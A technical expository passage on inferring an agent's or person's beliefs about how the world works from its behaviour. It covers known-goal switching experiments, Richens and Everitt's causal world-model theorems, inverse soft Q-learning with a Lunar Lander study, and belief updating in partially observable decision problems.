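So far the learner has had to infer both what the demonstrator wants and what it believes. But sometimes the goal is hardly in doubt. A tennis player wants to win the point, a doctor wants patients to recover, and an experimenter can pay people to reach a target. The learner can then use the same equations to infer beliefs from behaviour and the known reward.

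In the two-door corridor, for instance, a learner who knows that the person cares only about the rooms and values the café 1.54 more can conclude that the person is certain the rooms are swapped. If the person values the café 3 more, many beliefs fit, because the equation determines only how much more likely the person thinks the café is to be on the left than on the right.

Larger problems leave more open. In the example with ten states and four actions, a known goal still leaves 360 belief probabilities, and each policy supplies only 30 numbers. By count, the learner needs at least 12 tasks with different known rewards, and the demonstrator must hold the same beliefs in all of them. (An algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning pools tasks in this way.)

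### The switching point

A learner who can alter the environment can measure an agent's beliefs one at a time. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), Lionel Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. An experimenter varies how often each treatment works and finds the point where the agent switches between them. At that point the agent expects equal utility from both treatments, which gives an equation for its estimate of their effects.

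*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this equation solvable by mixing an unknown situation with a fully known one. Suppose every patient responds to exactly one of two treatments, A or B, and a doctor values each cure at 1. Everyone on a ward has just had a new vaccine, and the learner wants to know what share of them, p, the doctor expects to respond to A. The doctor gives everyone B, which shows only that p is at most one half.

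The learner now adds patients who are certain to respond to A, and tells the doctor how many there are but not which ones. For the original patients, B beats A by 1 − 2p. For the added patients, A beats B by 1. If the original patients make up a fraction q of the ward, the doctor is indifferent when

q (1 − 2p) = (1 − q) × 1

Suppose the doctor switches to A when the added patients reach 20% of the ward. Then q is 0.8 and p is 0.375. (At that point the doctor expects half of the whole ward to respond to each treatment.)

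In general, let G be the advantage of the usual choice in the unknown situation, and K the advantage of the alternative in the known one. Then G = K(1 − q)/q. The learner gets K from the utility function, so the method requires knowing the goal.

Repeating the experiment on an unvaccinated ward shows whether the doctor thinks the vaccine matters. If p changes, the doctor acts as if the vaccine affects which treatment works. Richens and Everitt apply the same step to each variable in turn, starting with those that directly affect the utility and working back to their causes, holding the other variables fixed as needed.

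### What Richens and Everitt prove

They describe the environment with a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one or more variables, each by a rule that ignores every other variable, for instance by fixing, shifting or reversing its value. It can also hide some of what the demonstrator normally sees. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random with stated probabilities. Regret is again the shortfall from the best policy, here for the altered environment.

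If the demonstrator's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, then these policies determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most δ under every mixture, they determine an approximate model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ while δ is small, though the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Both results hold for almost all decision problems that meet these conditions:

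- The learner knows the utility function and sees the policy for every mixture, including mixtures that alter variables the demonstrator cannot observe.
- The decision does not affect any variable that goes on to influence the utility. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but a Markov decision process, where actions change the next state, does not. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such cases.
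- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment's variables.

"Almost all" means the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. One exception occurs when a variable changes the spread of a payoff but not its average, because someone who maximises expected utility doesn't respond to that variable.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a nearly correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They conclude that any agent that can adapt to so many changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Levine adds that this does not show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

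### Why good performance excludes serious mistakes

These theorems recover approximately the true model, because the demonstrator could not perform so well with a very inaccurate one. Suppose that 37.5% of the vaccinated patients respond to A, and that the doctor's regret never exceeds 0.05. The doctor must then switch when q is between 0.76 and 0.84, which corresponds to an estimate of p between 34% and 40%. A doctor who believes that A works for 90% of these patients will prescribe it and lose 0.25 per patient on the ordinary ward, which is five times the limit, so the theorem does not cover that doctor. Raising the limit far enough would include every doctor, but the policy would then give no information about the model, since even a completely random policy satisfies a large enough regret bound, as Richens and Everitt point out.

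The learner can still use the switching equation to measure false beliefs by assuming that the doctor maximises expected utility under their own beliefs, rather than assuming low regret. A doctor who wrongly thinks that A works for only 10% of vaccinated patients will switch when the added patients reach 44% of the ward. The learner can calculate the 10% from this switching point without knowing the true rate.

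But the doctor must also believe what the learner says about the added patients. If a doctor who expects 37.5% suspects that the learner has added only half as many as announced, the doctor will switch at an announced 40%, and the learner will infer an estimate of 17%.

### Probing beliefs with long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a companion theorem for environments where actions do change the state. The experimenter gives the agent goals of up to n steps. If the agent always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, its policy determines the transition probabilities with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. According to Levine, this holds even for agents that usually fail.

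Long goals reveal errors in an agent's world model because small mistakes compound. Suppose an action works 50% of the time but the agent believes it works 60% of the time. If the agent can aim for either at most 55 successes in 100 attempts or more than 55, it chooses more than 55. It then achieves its goal about 14% of the time, whereas it would have achieved the other goal about 86% of the time. With 1,000 attempts and a threshold of 550, its chance falls to about 0.07%. No agent with this false belief can maintain a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate as goals get longer.

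Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that real agents cannot meet such a standard for goals of every length. If a deterministic policy ignores history and is not optimal, then for any chosen fraction, its relative success rate falls below that fraction on some long enough goal. They therefore test one transition at a time. The agent chooses between aiming for exactly r successes in n attempts and aiming for exactly r + 1. An agent that plans well prefers r + 1 when it thinks the probability of success is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). With n = 9, an agent that first prefers the lower number at r = 3, as r increases, acts as if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.4.

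Their theorem covers finite environments in which every state is reachable from every other, and deterministic policies that fall short of the best success rate by at most a fraction δ, below one half, on these test goals. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

Lu and colleagues certify that a transition meets the standard by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability or a good estimate of it. The procedure therefore finds the parts of the world that the agent understands. In a simulated maze of 625 squares, an agent with an incomplete map reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. The agent often got stuck in loops when the task used objects at uncertified transitions.

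### Beliefs about an environment the learner has not tested

In practice a learner may have observed only one environment. Bellot and colleagues work out how much those observations constrain what the agent would choose in another. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under its own model and that the learner can observe the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent must also be "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment.

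Now suppose someone fixes certain variables at values z and the agent knows this. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the learner can rule out a decision d*. In the simplest case, the outcome Y is either good (1) or bad (0) and the agent has no further information about the case. The learner can then rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) > 1

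The first term is the probability, under decision d in the original environment, that the variables already had the values z and the outcome was good. The second is the probability under d* that they had those values and the outcome was bad. The observations constrain the agent's beliefs only about cases that already had those values. For the remaining cases, the agent might believe that fixing z makes d fail every time and d* succeed every time. The condition holds when d is better even then. (The general theorem gives a similar inequality for each context that the agent might observe.)

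This condition is hard to satisfy. If the decision does not influence the fixed variables, neither term can exceed the original probability of z, so z must already have occurred in more than half of cases. In the paper's medical example, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and a second drug gives everyone that blood pressure. One model that fits all the observations predicts recovery rates of 80% with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. Another fits equally well but predicts 40% and 80%. The learner therefore cannot predict which treatment the agent will choose, even though it knows the goal and has unlimited data.

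Observing more environments helps. If the agent is grounded in several environments that each fix some of the relevant variables, the learner can use whichever pair gives the tightest limits on the two decisions. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the learner can't rule out any decision if the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how.

Small errors in the agent's beliefs loosen these limits but don't remove them. In the medical example, exact grounding implies that the agent considers treatment 1 at most 0.4 less useful than treatment 0. If the agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 in total, the limit rises to 0.55. But if the agent's goal has no known relation to the utility that the learner observes, the limit rises to 1, the largest possible difference, and the learner can infer nothing about the agent's choice from the observations.

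### Models that excuse bad performance

When a demonstrator performs badly at a known goal, a learner may look for beliefs that would make its behaviour sensible. Lu and colleagues prove that such beliefs must be some distance from the truth. Take goals that each consist of requirements on the next n steps. Suppose that under the true dynamics, the policy falls short of the best possible success rate on every goal by more than a fraction κ. Suppose also that under some other model, it falls short by at most δ, where δ is below κ. Then for at least one state and action, that model misplaces more than

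(κ − δ)S / [(2 − δ)n]

of the probability of the next states, where S is the best possible chance of achieving the goal under the true dynamics. The proof uses the fact that if two models never disagree about more than a fraction D of the probability in a single step, their predicted success rates over n steps differ by at most nD. The wrong model must therefore be far enough from the truth to account for the gap in performance.

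Suppose the person in the corridor wants coffee and always goes left, into the library. Then n and S are 1, δ is 0 and κ can be anything below 1, so any model that explains this behaviour misplaces at least half the probability for one of the doors. This limit is exact, because someone who thinks each door is equally likely to lead to the café has no reason to prefer the right one. But the person could also believe that the rooms are swapped, or that both doors lead to the café. We can therefore infer from the goal and the behaviour that the person is badly wrong about at least one door, but not which one.

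Lu and colleagues also state that one can always construct a model that explains the policy, but their proof assumes that such a model exists, and for some goals none does. If the goal is to take the left door now and the demonstrator takes the right one, no belief about where the doors lead can explain the choice. False beliefs alone also cannot explain de Oliveira and Lamba's unjustifiable choices once the goal is known. In less clear cases, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, poor performance may come from a wrong model or from bad planning, and their method cannot distinguish the two.

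### Measuring the goal as well

All these inferences change if the learner is wrong about the goal. Suppose the doctor on the vaccinated ward values a cure with A three times as much as a cure with B, and so switches when a quarter of the ward responds to A. If the doctor switches when the added patients make up 20% of the ward, p is about 6%, but a learner who assumes that all cures count equally will infer 37.5%.

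The learner could try to measure the doctor's values first, by assembling a ward of patients whose responses are already certain and telling the doctor what share responds to each treatment. A doctor who values all cures equally switches treatments when half the patients respond to A, and one who values cures with A three times as much switches at a quarter. The doctor's beliefs about the vaccine don't affect this choice. The learner can then infer p from the vaccinated ward, and seems to have recovered both the goal and the belief.

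This works only if the doctor understands the announcements. A doctor who wants patients to stay ill and always confuses the two response types switches at the same point in every mixture as a well-meaning doctor who identifies them correctly. This is the same reversal as with the visitor who read every floor plan upside down. Levine likewise concludes that behaviour cannot reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions. Knowing the goal rules out the first doctor, but the learner has to get that knowledge from something other than the doctor's choices.

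## Simulations and user studies that estimate a demonstrator's world model

Researchers have tested algorithms that estimate believed dynamics from actions by setting the demonstrator's goal, which is the simplest way to know it. They have used video games, which come with an objective, and simulated agents, whose reward the programmer chooses. In a simulation, they can also check the estimate against the agent's false belief, because the programmer chose that too.

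### Rewards and dynamics from one record

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, aimed to estimate the reward, the believed dynamics P̂ and the true dynamics P from recorded behaviour. They did this because experts rarely take bad actions or enter bad states, so a learner who counts transitions finds out little about what would happen there. The avoidance is still informative, because an expert who always walks around a forest on the way to a goal probably expects trouble in it.

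Their method looks for the parameters that make the record most probable. It maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

For each candidate reward and P̂, the method solves the soft Bellman equation to get π. It then computes how π changes with each parameter, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the sum, and repeats.

The reward and P̂ affect only the first term, and P affects only the second. If all three are free, the recorded transitions provide no information about the expert's beliefs, and the theorem that some reward fits any policy under any P̂ still applies. Herman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by assuming that the expert knows the true dynamics, so that P̂ equals P. Both terms then constrain the same probabilities, and the expert's choices provide evidence about the true dynamics.

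Herman and colleagues tested the joint method on a grid laid over a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the simulated expert had to weigh shortcuts against reliable routes. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately, and it came closer to the true dynamics and policy. It also did better when they transferred the estimates to a second image.

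These gains depend on the expert's beliefs being correct. An expert with an exaggerated fear of forests would have biased the method towards overstating the danger, especially where the data included few steps through the forest. Herman and colleagues left the difference between the expert's beliefs and the truth for future work.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, addressed false beliefs directly. Their learner first estimates the demonstrator's world model, P̂, from tasks with known rewards, then uses it to interpret behaviour in a task whose reward it doesn't know. Others had already estimated world models in narrower settings. Golub and colleagues estimated the internal models of brain–machine interface users, assuming linear dynamics, and Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational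 games by choosing from a fixed list of candidates.

The obvious algorithm would propose a P̂, solve the planning problem for every task, compare the resulting policies with the recorded actions, and adjust P̂. But every adjustment means solving all the planning problems again, which is impractical when the states are continuous. Inverse soft Q-learning adjusts the plans and the beliefs at the same time:

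1. Give each task i its own function Qᵢ, stored as a table or a neural network. Give all the tasks a single shared P̂.
2. Turn each Qᵢ into a policy πᵢ with the softmax rule (λ = 1), and compute how probable it makes the actions recorded in that task.
3. Compute how far each Qᵢ is from being a correct plan under P̂. This is the soft Bellman error, where Rᵢ is the known reward and vᵢ is the log-sum-exp of Qᵢ:

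   δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ vᵢ(s′)]

4. Adjust every Qᵢ and P̂ together to make this total as small as possible:

   −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions in all tasks, and the second over all tasks, states and actions. The constant ρ sets the penalty for plans that don't follow from the beliefs.

If a user keeps pressing the left button, the first sum favours a higher Q for that button. The reward is fixed, so the error δ grows unless P̂ changes to predict that the button leads somewhere valuable. The calculation does not use the states that actually followed, because the user may have expected different ones.

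For continuous states, Reddy and colleagues compute the errors only at randomly sampled states and actions, and P̂ predicts a single next state instead of a distribution.

### Several tasks, and a limit on possible mistakes

With one task, many beliefs still explain the actions equally well. Reddy and colleagues describe a degenerate P̂ in which every action leads straight to the best state for that task, such as the target in a navigation game. Taken literally, this P̂ can't explain a preference among actions, because a softmax user would press all the buttons equally often if they all led to the target. A slightly different P̂ does fit, in which the buttons the user favours lead to the target with high probability and the others lead somewhere worse.

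Additional tasks constrain P̂ further. If the target moves to another corner, the same P̂ must also explain the new pattern of presses, and a P̂ in which every button leads to the old target cannot explain them. This approach assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same across tasks, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive.

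Their other remedy restricts P̂ to outcomes that some action could really bring about:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a user who takes action a in state s intends to do b. The model assumes that the user may confuse the effects of different actions but knows which effects are possible. The coffee drinker who has swapped the library and the café fits this assumption, because they go left intending to do what the right door does. Someone who believes in a secret passage does not fit, because no real action leads through it. The learner must also know the true dynamics or estimate them separately.

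Reddy and colleagues used a grid of 49 squares with four actions. An unrestricted P̂ has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free parameters, and each task's policy supplies 49 × 3 = 147 independent values. The learner would therefore need 64 tasks, but the grid has only 49 possible targets. With the restriction, the learner has to estimate f, which has 49 × 4 × 3 = 588 free parameters, so four tasks could in principle be enough.

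### Three methods on a gridworld

Reddy and colleagues simulated users who planned well given their beliefs but were wrong about what their controls did. One user had the same confusion everywhere, for example about a "left" button that really moved them down, while another had confusions that varied from place to place. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations per training task and compared the estimated P̂ with the beliefs they had programmed. Accuracy rose with the number of tasks, and the uniform confusion was much easier to recover than the varying one. Restricting P̂ to possible outcomes helped with the uniform confusion but had mixed effects with the varying one.

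They then compared three ways of inferring an unknown reward from a user with the uniform confusion, and scored each by the true reward that a policy trained on the inferred one would collect:

| Method | What it assumes about beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum causal entropy | The user knows the real controls | Failed to recover the reward |
| Joint estimation, adapted from Herman and colleagues | Unknown, estimated together with the reward | Better than random, much worse than two-stage |
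| Two-stage | Estimated beforehand from tasks with known rewards | Accurate rewards |

The standard method fails because it treats the user's confusion about the controls as a preference.

The joint method bears most directly on the ambiguity theorems, and its weak result agrees with them. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann to explain it. The two-stage method does better because it is also given the rewards of the training tasks. They note in a footnote that inverse soft Q-learning can in principle run without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. This limitation is important because a learner that observes people in ordinary life seldom has a supply of tasks whose goals are known for certain.

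Another simulation used continuous motion. The simulated user had to steer a point to a target and kept overshooting because it believed that the arrow keys set the point's velocity, when they set its acceleration. From 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed the keys controlled velocity directly and the point had no inertia. But it had only eight numbers to estimate, and the user's true belief was one of the combinations it could represent.

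### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

To test whether this applies to people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants, with an average age of 24, play Lunar Lander. In their version, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could stand in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

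The algorithm could not search over every possible belief about physics, so it considered 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power, and estimated how much weight to give each setting. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters, so Reddy and colleagues searched over it separately. The best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. At a slower speed, forces are weaker and the craft falls more gently, and the players' choices would have been closer to optimal. This matches the researchers' observation that people played as though they underestimated gravity.

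The assistance system did not need to know where the player wanted to land. At each moment, it used the estimated beliefs to infer what the player expected their chosen action to do, then carried out the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. In the corridor, such a system would lead a coffee drinker who chose the left door through the right door.

Assisted players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Both effects were very large relative to the variation between people (F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 in each case). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft with quick bursts. Their ratings changed too, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

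| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The third row is surprising because the assistance was overriding the players' commands. The players apparently felt that the craft now did what they intended.

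Reddy and colleagues assisted each participant using a model trained on the unassisted play of all earlier participants. They afterwards fitted a model to that participant's own unassisted play to confirm that it gave the same result. So the players shared whatever the slower game speed represents.

### Whether the players believed in slower physics

The study shows that a slow-physics model is useful for helping people land, but this doesn't establish that the players held the corresponding belief. The NeurIPS referees of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) raised several doubts relevant to this question. One asked why the gridworld users' beliefs would stay false when they could see the results of their actions, and suggested that a person might know the dynamics perfectly well but fail to choose the right action in time.

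The same explanation is plausible for Lunar Lander. A player with slow reactions brakes late, and so does a player who thinks the craft falls slowly. Both would play better in a slower game. Pausing the game before each decision could separate the two explanations, because slow reactions would stop mattering but a mistaken belief about gravity would still lead to late braking. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with something simpler because the real dynamics are too demanding to plan with. P̂ would then describe the model used for planning rather than everything the player knows.

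The assumed goal may also be wrong. The reward given to the algorithm penalised speed and tilt as well as crashing. A player who enjoyed descending fast would score lower on that reward, and an algorithm that could adjust only the beliefs would have to attribute the fast descent to a misjudgement of physics. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite error when it attributes the effects of mistaken beliefs to preferences. A taste for speed is unlikely to explain the whole result, since players crashed often and hardly anyone plays in order to crash. But the same referee also asked how to make a person pursue a specified reward outside a game, and that question has no easy answer.

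Reddy and colleagues also never used the beliefs estimated in the human study to recover a person's unknown reward, which is the inference that matters most here. Another referee proposed a simple test in which people would pursue a different objective in the same game, such as hovering, and the algorithm would try to identify it. The evidence that estimated beliefs improve reward inference therefore comes from simulated users with scrambled buttons.

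### A prior in favour of accurate beliefs

Without tasks of known reward, a learner can still assume that experts are mostly right. Wei and colleagues turned this assumption into a dial. Their prior, mentioned earlier, gives a reward and a P̂ a weight proportional to

exp(η Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a))

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. (They write λ for η, which here would clash with the noise level.) A high η means that the learner considers the expert's model very accurate. After adding the evidence from the actions, the learner maximises the average of

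log π(a | s) + η log P̂(s′ | s, a)

When η = 1, this objective has the same form as the one Herman and colleagues used when they set beliefs equal to the truth. It has almost no preference for accurate beliefs when η is near zero.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of η on a grid of 25 squares where the expert walks to the top right corner. A correct estimate would put all the reward on that square. The estimate put 21% there with η = 0.001, 43% with η = 0.5 and 41% with η = 10, compared with 36% for a method that estimated the dynamics first and then froze them. At the lowest η, the estimated dynamics P̂ often included impossible diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. The expert's progress was therefore explained partly by overly optimistic dynamics.

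The expert in this grid had accurate beliefs, so the experiment favours a learner that assumes accuracy. When the demonstrator is mistaken, the prior pushes the estimate away from their actual belief. The coffee drinker, for example, thinks it 90% likely that the café is on the left, but each recorded trip through the left door ends in the library, an outcome to which they gave a probability of 0.1. After ten such trips with η = 0.5, the prior favours the belief that the left door certainly leads to the library over the drinker's actual belief by a factor of 100,000, and the factor grows with each further trip. The drinker's choices cannot correct this, because a preference for the library explains them just as well.

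If the reward is unrestricted, the exact value of η doesn't affect the best estimate, as long as it is above zero. For every P̂, some reward fits the actions perfectly, so the best estimate is the P̂ that best predicts the recorded transitions. The learner therefore arrives at rational expectations for everything the record covers. The actions can pull P̂ away from the truth only when the reward is restricted, for instance to depend on the state alone.

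### What the benchmark scores measure

Wei and colleagues then tested their two algorithms, one of which is a simplified version for high η, in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to make jointed figures run or hop. They used three figures, with three datasets and ten expert trajectories for each, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They weighted predicting transitions 100 times as heavily as explaining the expert's actions. Their algorithms outperformed the competing methods in six of the nine combinations of figure and dataset. The difference from the best method was very small in two others, and a competing method was clearly better in the last.

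It would be tempting to conclude that the algorithms succeeded because they found out what the experts believed. Their own analysis gives another explanation. When η is high, P̂ has to match the recorded transitions, and what remains of the objective is

(reward collected in the record) − (value that P̂ promises from the start)

The learner can increase this difference by making P̂ more pessimistic wherever the data contain no transitions that contradict it. P̂ then becomes roughly accurate where the expert went and close to the worst case elsewhere. A robot trained on it stays near the states the expert visited, which is sensible when data are limited. But an expert who never visited a region might have believed anything about it, and there is no reason to think they expected the worst case.

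The accompanying performance guarantee limits how far the trained program can fall short of the expert, and the limit tightens as P̂ approaches the real dynamics. An estimate that reproduced an expert's false beliefs would have a worse guarantee. High scores are therefore evidence that P̂ is useful for control, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone believed it. Wei and colleagues name priors for biased human demonstrators as future work.

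### Later work

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (AISTATS 2026) also uses experts' choices to learn about the world. It estimates the true dynamics from experts who act nearly optimally, and treats gaps in their records as information. One application is the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care. If doctors rarely give a certain drug to a certain kind of patient, few records show what it would do, but the doctors' choices suggest that it would work badly. The method improved decisions in both synthetic and clinical settings. If doctors share a misconception, though, the method could build it into the estimated dynamics, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning would attribute it to their preferences.

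*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) passively monitors a person to estimate their beliefs about the current state of a household, such as where objects are. In a simulated home, the estimates were much closer to the person's beliefs than those beliefs were to the truth, so a robot could use the estimates to work out which objects to tell the person about. The method assumes that the person perceives perfectly and interprets objects as the robot does. It tracks beliefs about the current state rather than about the effects of actions, but it shows a way around the ambiguity, because knowing what someone has seen gives a learner evidence about their beliefs that doesn't depend on their goals.

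In the study of perception and movement, *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) uses a neural network to speed up the estimation of people's prior beliefs and the costs they attach to errors and effort. A person who throws short may expect targets to be near or may find long throws tiring, so beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart here too. The method can help identify which factors cause this confusion. Straub and Rothkopf checked it against exact solutions on synthetic data, then applied it to three tasks with human participants.

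Schwarzer and colleagues' network, described earlier, goes further than the two-stage approach by not modelling beliefs separately. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticises work such as Reddy and colleagues' for assuming that a person's policy never changes. That assumption may have been roughly right for Lunar Lander, where participants playing without assistance gave the statement that they improved over time an average rating of only 3.08 out of 7.

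### Whether people fit the model class

All these simulations draw the demonstrator from the same family of models that the learner searches. The scrambled buttons fit the function f exactly, and the user who ignored inertia matched one setting of the eight parameters. Success therefore shows that the algorithm can find the right answer when it is among the options, but not that human beliefs are among them. The tests are still useful, because the joint method failed even under this condition.

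Research on intuitive physics suggests that people's mistaken world models may take a form that a learner does not consider. Huang and Liu (2024), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, measured how people judge whether stacks of objects will fall. Their results fit a mental model in which the direction of gravity varies randomly around the vertical. This accounts for the illusion that tall objects are more likely to topple, because a smaller tilt in gravity is enough to topple them. A block twice as tall as it is wide falls when gravity tilts by about 27 degrees, and a block ten times as tall as it is wide falls at about 6 degrees. A learner that varies only the speed of a game cannot represent this belief, but it would still return a best-fitting speed, which might predict behaviour tolerably well.

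Adding parameters to the model of a demonstrator's beliefs is not a simple fix, because each one gives the learner another way to explain a preference as a mistake. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that larger belief models would need better ways of ruling out implausible answers.

A more direct check is to give people a known mental state and see whether the method finds it. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* did this for goals. The study used a model to predict how behaviour would differ between two control objectives, instructed human participants to pursue one or the other, and confirmed that their behaviour showed which instruction they had received. It then applied the method to monkeys, which cannot take such instructions. To apply the same design to beliefs, an experimenter could teach some participants a false rule about the controls,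 let them pursue a goal that the learner doesn't know, and test whether the learner recovers both the rule and the goal.

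## Telling acknowledged uncertainty from confident false belief

The simulated users with scrambled buttons never doubted their controls, since each planned with one fixed set of beliefs and could not look anything up. People who are unsure often do look things up, which gives a learner a new kind of evidence. A visitor who stops to read the floor plan shows that they don't yet know which door they want. The coffee drinker who is wrongly certain that the café is on the left walks past the plan, as does anyone who knows the building.

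The visitor with the plan knows they are uncertain. They spread probability over several possibilities and can act to find out which is true. The coffee drinker is confident in a false belief and sees no reason to check it.

### Decisions about hidden facts

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the demonstrator can't see the state directly. After each action it receives an observation o, such as a sign or a sound. It keeps a belief b(s), which gives a probability to each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

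b′(s′) ∝ Ô(o | s′) Σₛ P̂(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here Ô(o | s′) is how likely the demonstrator thinks observation o is in state s′, and ∝ means that the demonstrator rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose someone gives a shop a 50% chance of being open. A passer-by, whom they expect to be right nine times out of ten, says it is closed. The person now gives the shop a 10% chance of being open.

The belief then takes the place of the state in the planning equations:

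Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) v(b′)

The last sum runs over everything the demonstrator might observe next, and b′ is the belief it would then hold. This sum gives information its value. An action that gives up immediate reward can still have the highest Q if the observation might improve a later choice. If every possible observation would lead to the same later choice, the demonstrator has no reason to give up reward for the information.

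### The noodle shop and the sign

A hungry person has time for one lunch. The noodle shop is worth 10 to them if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and the café is worth 6. Reading a sign that says whether the shop is open costs 1. Let p be the probability they give to its being open. Going straight to the shop is worth 10p and going straight to the café is worth 6. Someone who reads the sign first will then choose the better place, so reading it is worth

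−1 + 10p + 6(1 − p) = 5 + 4p

| Believed chance that the shop is open | Straight to the shop | Straight to the café | Read the sign first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The person reads the sign when p is between 25% and 83%. Outside that range, they are confident enough to skip it, whether or not they are right.

Now suppose the learner doesn't know how much this person likes noodles, and let u be the value of the open shop. Reading the sign is better than going straight to the shop only if 6(1 − p) is more than 1, so p must be below 83%. It is better than going straight to the café only if p(u − 6) is more than 1. Together, these conditions imply that u is above 7.2. A single trip to the sign therefore limits both the belief and the preference, and rules out that the person prefers the café to the open shop.

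A trip straight to the café is much less informative. The person may value noodles at 5, in which case they would go to the café whatever they believed about the shop. Or they may value noodles at 10 but be nearly sure the shop is closed. If the shop is open, a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate will rule out the second explanation and infer that they prefer the café.

Someone who walks straight to the shop must prefer noodles and think the shop is at least 83% likely to be open. If the learner can see that the shop is shut, it can also infer that the person has a false belief. But this inference assumes that the person cares only about lunch. A learner that allows for the person enjoying the walk itself can again explain the walk without attributing any mistake to them.

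Noise weakens the evidence from a single choice. Under the softmax rule with λ = 1, the totals in the table imply that someone who thinks the odds are even reads the sign 67% of the time, while someone who is certain that the shop is open still reads it 27% of the time. Seeing someone read the sign once therefore favours the hypothesis that they are uncertain by only about 2.5 to 1, though seeing them read it on five similar days would favour it by about 100 to 1.

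### What happens when a confident person meets evidence

Confidence also affects how people respond to news. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the noodle shop is open, and several passers-by, each right nine times out of ten, tell them one after another that it is closed. After the first warning, they still think it is 92% likely to be open, so they keep walking. After the second, they think it is 55% likely and go to read the sign. After the third, they think it is 12% likely and turn towards the café. Someone who started at 50% would have turned after the first warning.

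A learner that knows how much people trust passers-by could infer a person's original belief from the number of warnings. Before the first warning, though, a person who is 99% sure and wrong behaves like one who is 99% sure and right. A learner can observe signs of uncertainty, such as hesitating and checking, at any time. A confident error produces no such sign until evidence reaches the person, which may never happen, as with the driver who avoids the bridge because of an imagined traffic jam.

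A person may fail to check because they are short-sighted, not because they are confident. In slides for their work on inferring preferences from flawed choices, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman describe one type of short-sighted planner that ignores all rewards and costs after a certain time. Suppose the sign shows whether the shop has closed for good, and the person will eat nearby for ten days. Someone who plans for all ten lunches should read it if the chance of the shop being open is above 2.5%. Someone who considers only today's lunch will read it only if the chance is above 25%. If neither reads the sign, a learner that assumes far-sighted planning will infer that both are nearly certain the shop has closed, and may be wrong about the second.

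Another planner ignores any information it would gain after a certain time, even though the information would help it. If the sign is far enough away, this planner counts the trip as a loss of 1 with no benefit. At even odds, it values the detour at 5 and the café at 6, so it goes to the café. It acknowledges its uncertainty about whether the shop is open, but behaves exactly like someone who is sure that the shop is shut.

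The slides also include a hiker, John, who knows the exact chance of disaster on a tall peak but plans by imagining a limited number of outcomes. If the chance is 1% and he imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90% chance that he imagines no disaster. He then climbs as if the peak were safe, even though he would give the right number if asked about the risk.

### A joint model of wants, knowledge and temptation

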